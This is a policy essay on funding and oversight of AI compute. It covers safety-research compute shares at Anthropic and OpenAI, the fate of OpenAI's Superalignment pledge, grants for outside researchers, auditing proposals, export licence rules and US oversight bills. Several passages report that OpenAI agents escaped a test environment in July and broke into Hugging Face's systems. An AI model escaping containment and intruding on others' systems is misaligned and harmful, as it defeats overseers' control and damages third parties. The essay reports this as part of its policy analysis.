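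The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments, calls NAIRR's reliance on private support and lack of an authorised budget "concerning". If Congress provides no new money, NSF has to pay for NAIRR out of its other programmes, and CRA doubts that donations could make up the difference.

I find CRA's argument stronger for computing time than for access to models. The government can buy GPU-hours to replace donated ones, and a steady budget would make it possible to plan several years ahead. But it cannot buy a substitute for GPT or Claude, so researchers who study those models will depend on OpenAI and Anthropic whether they use donated credits or pay for access from a grant.

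Public money can also fall short. In April 2026 a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, 20% less than the $8.75 billion Congress enacted for the year before, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). President Trump had asked for about $4 billion. Either cut would make it harder for NSF to replace a donor that left, and the remaining federal machines will need replacing within a few years.

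## Who pays for the compute used in safety research?

AI developers pay for most of the compute used in safety research, which looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm or escaping human control. Most of the large-scale work happens inside companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, on the same rented machines that train their models and serve their customers, so safety teams compete with their companies' products for chips. Researchers elsewhere rely on governments, charities and sometimes the developers themselves for compute, and they get far less of it.

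### What the developers report

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of that, and Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic told investors that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but did not disclose how it divides compute or how much goes to safety.

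Anthropic gave a partial answer in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In one sample week in July, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%.

If that week was typical, safety research used about $356 million of compute in six months, or 4% of the whole bill. The true amount could be higher, because Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. It could also be lower, because the $5.93 billion includes internal uses other than AI research. The estimate is also based on a small sample, a single week that Anthropic chose, though the company says it will publish these measurements regularly.

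OpenAI has published no comparable figure. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had moved 5–10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That would be 95–190 MW of the 1.9 GW OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The shift followed a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

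Monitoring, which means using software to watch what AI agents do, could account for much of that shift. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's new system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and the company says it won't bill customers for it. A company that monitored everything at that rate would use a sixth of its compute on monitoring (0.2 ÷ 1.2), even if it ran no safety experiments. Monitoring helps control the models a company has now but doesn't necessarily produce methods for controlling more capable ones.

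### What became of OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to use 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" for this work over four years.

The team received far less, according to about half a dozen people interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Its compute came from the company's regular budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra GPUs between budgets. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker article, puts the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024,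 and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25.

OpenAI later said that it was keeping the commitment, and that the commitment covered safety work across the company. Its 2023 announcement had described the compute as being for the new team's effort.

The wording made the promise hard to check. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge was also a share of a fixed amount, while OpenAI's total capacity was growing quickly. A fifth of its capacity at the end of 2023 (about 0.2 GW) was 40 MW, which was 2% of its capacity by the end of 2025. If "secured" included machines on order, the pledge covered more compute, but it would still have shrunk as a share of the total.

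Internal politics also affected access to compute. Five sources said the team's access got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, although another said the problems had existed from the start. In February 2026, OpenAI researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing credits, and those who did not work on language models often got too little or none, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Chen rejected that account and said long-term research still took most of OpenAI's compute, though he gave no figure for safety.

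### Money for researchers outside the companies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. It awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund can also provide cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. Its 16 funders include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, the charity Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Applications are closed, and the institute did not expect to run a similar programme in 2026 but plans other academic grants.

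The institute also has more than 100 technical staff of its own. It says they have "substantial" computing resources, without giving an amount, and priority access to leading models.

FAR.AI, an American safety research nonprofit, supports academics and independent researchers with a $12 million grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. An expert with a strong track record has to nominate each researcher, because FAR.AI has too few people to assess open applications, according to its *Grantmaking*. FAR.AI planned to open public calls for applications. These terms may be out of date, since Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

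The Foresight Institute, a California nonprofit, wants safety researchers to own their machines. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* offers grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, that can pay for small local clusters. Grantees must publish their code, data and results, and Foresight prefers applicants who will work at its sites in person. The latest call closed on October 31, 2026, and reviews take about three months.

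Foresight argues that researchers who rent are exposed to rising prices and data leaks, and that a cloud company or government could reassign the machines to other users. Whether buying saves money depends on how much the machines are used. A GPU in a new H100 server cost about $40,600 in September 2026, as much as renting one for 14,800 hours at $2.75 an hour. Leaving out electricity, space and repairs, buying therefore pays off after about 20 months of constant use, or almost three and a half years if the chip is used half the time. An eight-GPU server costs about $324,000, more than three times Foresight's largest grant, so its grantees will probably buy cheaper chips.

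Other support comes as computing time. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, opened a free GPU cluster for safety researchers in 2023. In 2026, Anthropic advertised about $15,000 of compute a month for each fellow in its fellowship for outside researchers, enough to keep seven or eight H100s running.

### The amounts on one scale

The table converts these budgets to GPU-hours at $2.75 an hour, about what an H100 rented for in mid-September 2026, and $1.31 to the pound. It assumes that researchers spend the whole budget on chips. Most grants also pay salaries, so the true GPU-hours are lower. The last column shows how long Anthropic took to spend the same amount on training, research and internal use, at its average rate for the first half of 2026.

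| Budget | Amount | H100-hours it would buy | Time for Anthropic to spend it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest Alignment Project grant | £50,000 | 24,000 | 3 minutes |
| Largest typical Foresight grant | $100,000 | 36,000 | 4 minutes |
| Largest Alignment Project grant | £1 million | 476,000 | 58 minutes |
| FAR.AI's grant programme | $12 million | 4.4 million | 9 hours |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | 12.9 million | 26 hours |
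| Anthropic's safety compute, first half of 2026 (estimate) | $356 million | 129 million | 11 days |

Anthropic's $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use would buy about 2.2 billion GPU-hours at this price. It probably got more, because large customers pay less. The 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would supply about 5.2 billion GPU-hours in six months. Dividing its whole bill by that gives $1.73 an hour, and at that rate the $5.93 billion would buy about 3.4 billion GPU-hours.

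Much of Anthropic's spending goes on training models to sell. Outside research can still be worthwhile, since a good idea about safety may need very little computing, but outside researchers can't repeat most of what a developer does at full scale.

### Which studies need which machines

The memory needed to run a model sets the minimum number of chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 gigabytes and fits on a standard H100, which has 80. A trillion-parameter model needs 13 H100s, or in practice two eight-GPU servers, which together would rent for $44 an hour. A $100,000 grant would pay for about three months of continuous use.

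Many safety studies are possible on this scale if the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Researchers can search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, examine its internal calculations or test whether extra training removes its good behaviour. FAR.AI has funded work of this kind, including a Berkeley project to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess and Go better than people.

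Retraining takes more memory because the chips also hold the gradients and running averages of past gradients. A common way to retrain a whole model needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or at least 14 H100s for the 70-billion-parameter model and 200 for a trillion-parameter model. Researchers can avoid most of this extra memory use by training a small add-on and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

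Researchers need large clusters to study how a training method affects a frontier-sized model. Repeating the 54 days of training that Meta logged for Llama 3 would take up to 21 million GPU-hours, or $58 million. That is more than the first round of the Alignment Project and FAR.AI's programme combined. A fair test also needs a second run without the new method. At one hundredth of the size, both runs together would cost about $1.2 million, just within the Alignment Project's largest grant, but the result might not hold for a bigger model.

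Some safety research requires access to a model or its training records as well as computing power. About 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July ran an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. An outside team could not have rented that model. Credits let researchers send a closed model questions and read its answers, but studying how it reaches them requires its weights or internal activity, and studying how a behaviour developed requires its training records.

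Only the developer can provide those. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Anthropic says the outside evaluators will get access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would help the few organisations it invites, but an uninvited graduate student would still have to work on open models.

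### When the company under study supplies the compute

A company that pays for research on its own models has an interest in the results. It could refuse to fund a critical project, withdraw compute credits halfway through or ask to see findings before publication. Even if it does none of this, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid unwelcome topics. In both the Alignment Project and Anthropic's fellowship, developers pay for research on the kind of systems they sell.

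Pooling money from several funders makes safety research less dependent on any one company. Public bodies, charities and companies all support the Alignment Project, which also has an expert advisory board. No single company can end the programme by leaving, although companies could still influence it together. Credits for closed models are harder to protect, because only the company that runs a model can supply them.

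Foresight's requirement to publish code and data lets others check the work, no matter who paid for it. NAIRR offers another safeguard by letting applicants hide their proposals from corporate partners. Researchers who own their hardware avoid the cloud company's influence, but they can study only open models on it.

The conflict is sharper inside a developer, where the same executives set the launch schedule and decide how many chips the safety team gets. The Superalignment team had a public promise of compute and a famous founder, but it still could not get its requests approved. A published figure for the team's compute, checked by outsiders, would at least have exposed the shortfall while the team still existed.

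### Proposals for a minimum share

Several people have proposed that developers set aside a fixed share for safety. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues called for at least a third of research budgets. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggested a legal minimum in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), with 25% as an example. These percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things.

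| Figure | Share | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bengio and colleagues' proposal, 2023 | At least a third | AI research budget, including salaries |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years |
| OpenAI's shift, 2026 | 5–10% | All computing resources, counting monitoring as safety |
| Anthropic's sample week, July 2026 | 6% | Compute used for AI research |
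| Lifland and colleagues' example, 2026 | 25% | All compute, for work the company publishes |

A 25% minimum would have required Anthropic to spend about $2.2 billion on safety compute in the first half of 2026, roughly six times the estimate above. Lifland and colleagues would also require companies to use, for example, 70% of their compute to serve customers. The two minimums would leave 5% for everything else, including training better models. Lifland and colleagues intend this, because their main aim is to slow AI development.

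The share of compute spent on safety is hard to measure because one experiment can serve both safety and commercial purposes. For example, safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots much easier to sell. Lifland and colleagues would avoid having to define safety research by requiring companies to publish their code and results, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to pass off a valuable trade secret as safety research. But it could still fill its quota with pointless experiments, and some real safety work, such as finding ways to misuse a model, is dangerous to publish.

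Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how auditors could measure the split:

1. The company logs every job on its machines, with the GPU-hours, the owner and the code or model used.
2. It converts the different chips to one unit and sorts the jobs, counting any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety.
3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category.
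4. An independent auditor checks the records.

Their rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which counts a job as capability work only if it helps capabilities at least as much as safety. Using their rule would therefore probably give a figure below 6%.

The random sample is more likely to catch large-scale mislabelling than small-scale. If a company had mislabelled 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise the project as mislabelled from its description.

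Companies could also do capability work on machines outside the audit. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than Anthropic's entire estimated safety share. With an error that large, auditors could enforce a 25% minimum with some confidence, but a 5% minimum would be almost meaningless.

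They would rather limit the compute used for capability research than set a minimum for safety research. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 66% to 20% of its compute, raises other research from 4% to 11% and gives most of the rest to customers. A limit is more practical because a company with few safety researchers could earn money from the spare machines instead of inventing experiments to meet a quota. The blog version roughly estimates that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They are not very confident in the details.

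Anthropic says some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This is another reason to be careful with any compute target, because a company could reach a high percentage with few good researchers or miss it with many.

A company can free up compute for safety research by taking it from serving customers or from training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If moving $100 million of compute from customers to safety research cut revenue at that average rate, the company would lose about $680 million in sales. Taking compute from training doesn't reduce revenue immediately but delays the next model. OpenAI says it took the compute for its safety research from training.

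*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. When the end of rapid AI development would greatly expand what customers get, society loses less if the compute comes from customers, because taking it from capability research delays that gain. Otherwise it makes sense to draw on both. In the model's baseline, extra safety work using compute taken from customers, most of it early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Gan also finds that society loses little by committing to a fixed share in advance, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

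These percentages depend on how much each GPU-hour improves safety, which nobody has measured. They show that a fixed share could be worthwhile under plausible assumptions, but a regulator cannot use them to choose between 10% and 25%.

Others would wait before imposing any share. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would move resources away from the riskiest research only after automated AI research passed a danger threshold set in advance. They support collecting more information now but are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. Waiting avoids imposing a rule that proves unnecessary, but it depends on noticing in time that the threshold has been passed.

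Developers could also agree among themselves on a share of compute for safety research, but American competition law makes that risky. Courts could treat an agreement between rivals to spend less on capabilities as restricting output or slowing innovation, according to Holland & Knight, and existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A single company can set its own minimum without that legal risk, but it may fall behind rivals that don't.

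## Who can oversee privately owned compute, and what has been proposed?

A government can bind every developer at once, so no company has to slow down alone. To enforce a limit, it needs something it can find and count, and compute is the model input that is easiest to find and count. The United States already uses compute to enforce limits. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Its domestic rules on how developers use their compute are mostly voluntary or limited to a few states.

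### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the standard argument. Building a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free, but a chip is a physical object, and four things follow from that or from the way companies make chips:

1. Large clusters are hard to hide, because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI followed the construction at Abilene from satellite images.
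2. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, while a leaked algorithm is out for good.
3. Regulators can measure computing power and check a company's report of it.
4. Few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most accelerators, TSMC makes the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

Governments could use this to see who is building what, direct computing power towards useful work and enforce rules. The paper's examples include an international chip registry and mandatory reports of training runs. Its authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, disagreed about which were desirable. They warned that the controls could expose private data and trade secrets or concentrate power, and they advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

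*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) focuses on cloud companies, which rent out machines. These companies could secure their machines, keep records, check who their customers are and cut off those who break the rules. They already need to know how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, to run their service and send bills.

That approach misses developers that own their machines, because a duty to check customers would leave them checking themselves. Three such developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, accounted for 3.2 million of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

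### What chip counts miss

Compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do, because algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. Also, some dangerous models are small, such as specialised ones for military use. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work well.

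Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. If each site had a different landlord, no landlord would see the whole run.

Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from serving customers. Ordinary training can be recognised by its heavy network traffic and synchronised swings in power use, while serving needs only small, independent groups of chips. But in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from the results, chips spend much of their time generating answers, which resembles serving. AI agents doing a developer's own research also look much like agents working for a customer. A rule about training runs would therefore miss much of the work that most worries safety researchers.

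### Thresholds in current law and bills

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York has a similar law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois passed one in 2026.

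Bills in Congress also use thresholds. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and only Congress could approve a change, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

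The table puts these on one scale, based on the assumptions that an H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number formats used for training, a training job achieves 40% of that, and an hour on an H100 costs $2.75.

| Rule or bill | Threshold | H100-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US licence rule | Capacity of about 750 H100s | 6.6 million a year | $18 million a year |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | 7 million | $19 million |
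| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $100 million of compute | 36 million | $100 million |
| California's SB 53; Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations | 69 million | $191 million |

The licence rule has the lowest threshold. A company with 750 H100s would need more than ten years to cross California's threshold, while one with 100,000 would cross it in about a month. As chips get cheaper, a threshold based on a fixed number of operations applies to increasingly small companies, while one based on a fixed cost exempts increasingly large training runs.

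### The licence rule of November 2026

The rule is the first American control on renting out computing power, rather than shipping chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a restricted company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea or 18 other countries.

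The rule still applies to chips after they are sold. A foreign data centre that starts renting existing machines to a Chinese company above the threshold needs a licence for them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must ask foreign data centres about their customers' owners, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Under the rule, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from the start of the rule, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

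The rule counts capacity in linked data centres together, which partly addresses the problem of training spread across data centres. But a Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators without any operator needing a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre operator challenging the rule in court could cite both the earlier advice and the department's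 support for the bill. The department is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

Even if the rule survives, it depends on who the customer is and does not regulate how safe the work is. An American developer can train any model on a million chips without this licence. The department will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so a Chinese customer could still get permission.

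### The White House Accord

For American developers, the main federal arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. It creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

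On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
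| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, so it leaves out many owners of the compute. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which supply much of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, did not sign it. Microsoft had separately agreed in May to let the government test its models, as had Google DeepMind and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

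The US government has also used more direct pressure, forcing Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The government can therefore sometimes stop a model without owning the computers it runs on.

### What landlords, lenders and clouds can do

A private owner can take machines away with far less justification than a government would need. SpaceX, for example, can end its May 2026 contracts with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without having to persuade anyone. Under Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico described in October, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

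Most of Anthropic's other suppliers have less freedom to leave, because take-or-pay contracts usually bind both sides for years. Standard cloud terms let the provider suspend a customer that breaks its acceptable-use rules, though a customer as large as OpenAI can probably negotiate narrower terms.

Lenders set conditions to make sure they are repaid. Broadcom and Google can step in if the rent on Anthropic's chips or buildings goes unpaid, but that gives them no reason to ask what a model can do.

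Some contract terms make slowing down more expensive. In a blog post on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At its rate of spending in the first half of 2026, six weeks of compute for training, research and internal use cost about $1.4 billion. Anthropic could use the chips for other work, but it could not cancel most of the bill. If a longer pause cut its revenue below the level agreed with Broadcom, paying rent in notes would also cost more.

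The cloud company usually knows the most about its customer. It can see how many chips are running, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them, even if encryption or its contract stops it from reading the work itself. Anthropic warned investors that this was a commercial risk. At an Anthropic Direct site, where the developer controls the software and the landlord provides only the building, the landlord may know little more than how much electricity the site uses.

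### Customer checks and chip location

The simplest proposal is to make cloud companies identify every large customer, record its usage and report very large jobs to a regulator. The licence rule already requires part of this for foreign data centres. The companies would pay for the checks and pass the cost on, and would still buy and replace their own machines. The main objections are that reports could leak customers' plans and that a customer could split a job between providers. A regulator could piece a split job together from all the providers' reports, which no single provider could do.

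A location check would show where a chip is. The chip answers a coded message from a computer at a known place, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

Greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. A chip in Shanghai could not pass for one in Singapore, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, because its reply to a computer in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds.

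The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, has strengthened the argument for location checks. The company faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had said that he "counted every one" of the chips shipped there, which Senator Elizabeth Warren disputes (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). With location checks, the government would not have to rely on the seller's count.

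Nvidia has objected to built-in remote controls on its chips, arguing that attackers could exploit them. A location check requires less than a remote off switch, but it still needs a secure key inside the chip. The chipmaker would bear a small cost per chip. The check would not reveal who is using the chips, so chips in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would pass.

### Government evaluators inside companies

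The most ambitious bill on oversight is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills. Three rival bills and Anthropic's draft divide the work of oversight differently.

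| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who could stop one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | The government, which must approve each release |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised) | Independent organisations | The government |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | No new testers | The Homeland Security Department |
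| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills that deals directly with compute. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, or limit the inputs to its development. Those inputs include compute, so the centre could in principle cap it. To tell whether a company had kept to the cap, auditors would need records like those Dean and Larsen propose.

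Supporters of outside oversight include Rep. Sara Jacobs, who said "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others in a September letter asking the Senate for mandatory, independent audits. Amodei's November post also backs evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He raises the possibility of making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

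Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing development is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Trump prefers that the companies police themselves. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, so they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a Trump veto.

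The scope and penalties of a shutdown power matter as much as who holds it. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach of Hugging Face, but it would probably not have covered that breach, which began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The largest penalty, for defying an emergency order, is $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $184 million a day, so a company of that size could afford to disobey for a while.

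Developers would still own or rent the machines under all of these bills, and they would probably have to supply the computing time for tests. Taxpayers would pay the government's evaluators. An earlier House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every two days in the first half of 2026. If testing took 1% of Anthropic's compute, it would cost the company about $90 million every six months, nearly twice the centre's entire proposed budget for that period.

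Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that outside auditors depend on data and computing power that private companies control, and that most people able to evaluate frontier models work for those companies. On-site evaluators would have that access, but the government would still have to hire them away from employers that pay far more.

### Sanders's fund and Warren's tax

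Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed giving the public half of the largest AI companies. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales, creating a fund he estimates would be worth nearly $7 trillion. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares to block decisions that harm the public, according to Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). Trump and OpenAI have also expressed interest in a public stake, but a much smaller one.

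Sanders wants the fund to pay out 5% a year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If AI shares collapsed, households would lose income they had come to expect. Sanders says the public would lose nothing, which is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares.

If the companies funded the payout with an ordinary dividend, they would have less cash for machines. They would also have to pay the other shareholders an equal amount, bringing the total to about $700 billion. That is nearly as much as the capital expenditure Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect in 2026, and their spending has already outgrown their cash. The fund could sell shares instead, but the public's stake would then shrink over time.

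Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) objects that officials might misuse so large a fund and that Norway has struggled to keep politics out of its own. Norway and Alaska, which Sanders cites as models, paid for their funds with oil and gas income, not by taking shares in companies. Taking half of Meta would give the fund only a tenth of Hyperion, because Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture, and taking half of Anthropic would give it mostly contracts to rent other people's machines. The companies would still have to replace the chips, and investors who feared a second tax might charge more to finance them.

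Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres. An excise is a tax on a particular product or activity, and a government could charge this one per kilowatt-hour, per chip or per megawatt. Virginia's new electricity tax adds about 1.1% to the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site. A federal tax at that rate would raise money without changing much about what companies build.

Owners would pay the tax and probably pass it on to tenants, as triple-net leases already do with property tax. Private companies would still be responsible for replacing machines. Opponents can argue that some sites would move abroad and that a hospital's servers should not be taxed like a frontier cluster. A high threshold would deal with the second objection. The tax could also help oversight, because its returns would show the government who owns the large sites and how big they are, which no public register does today.

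### Regulating compute like a utility

An electricity company with a local monopoly usually needs a regulator's approval for its prices. The nearest proposal for AI is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework she released in October 2026. It would require AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get a charter from Congress and a new approval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and charter fees would pay for the regulator.

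The framework would require Google to separate its TPUs from Gemini. Anthropic owns few machines, so it already comes close to meeting that condition. But the framework would also ban cross-ownership, and Anthropic's suppliers own some of its shares. The framework does not yet define an "AI company", so it is unclear exactly which companies it would cover.

Jayapal's plan does not set prices. If a regulator did, it would normally let the owner recover its costs plus a return on what it had invested:

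Allowed yearly revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × value of assets not yet written off

Suppose a one-gigawatt site cost $38 billion, with $26 billion spent on servers and $12 billion on assets that last twenty years. Suppose also that it costs $0.9 billion a year to run and the regulator allows a 9% return. Customers would pay about $10.1 billion in the first year if the regulator assumed servers last five years, and $13.6 billion if it assumed three. The regulator would therefore have to settle the dispute over how long chips last, and customers would pay for its mistakes.

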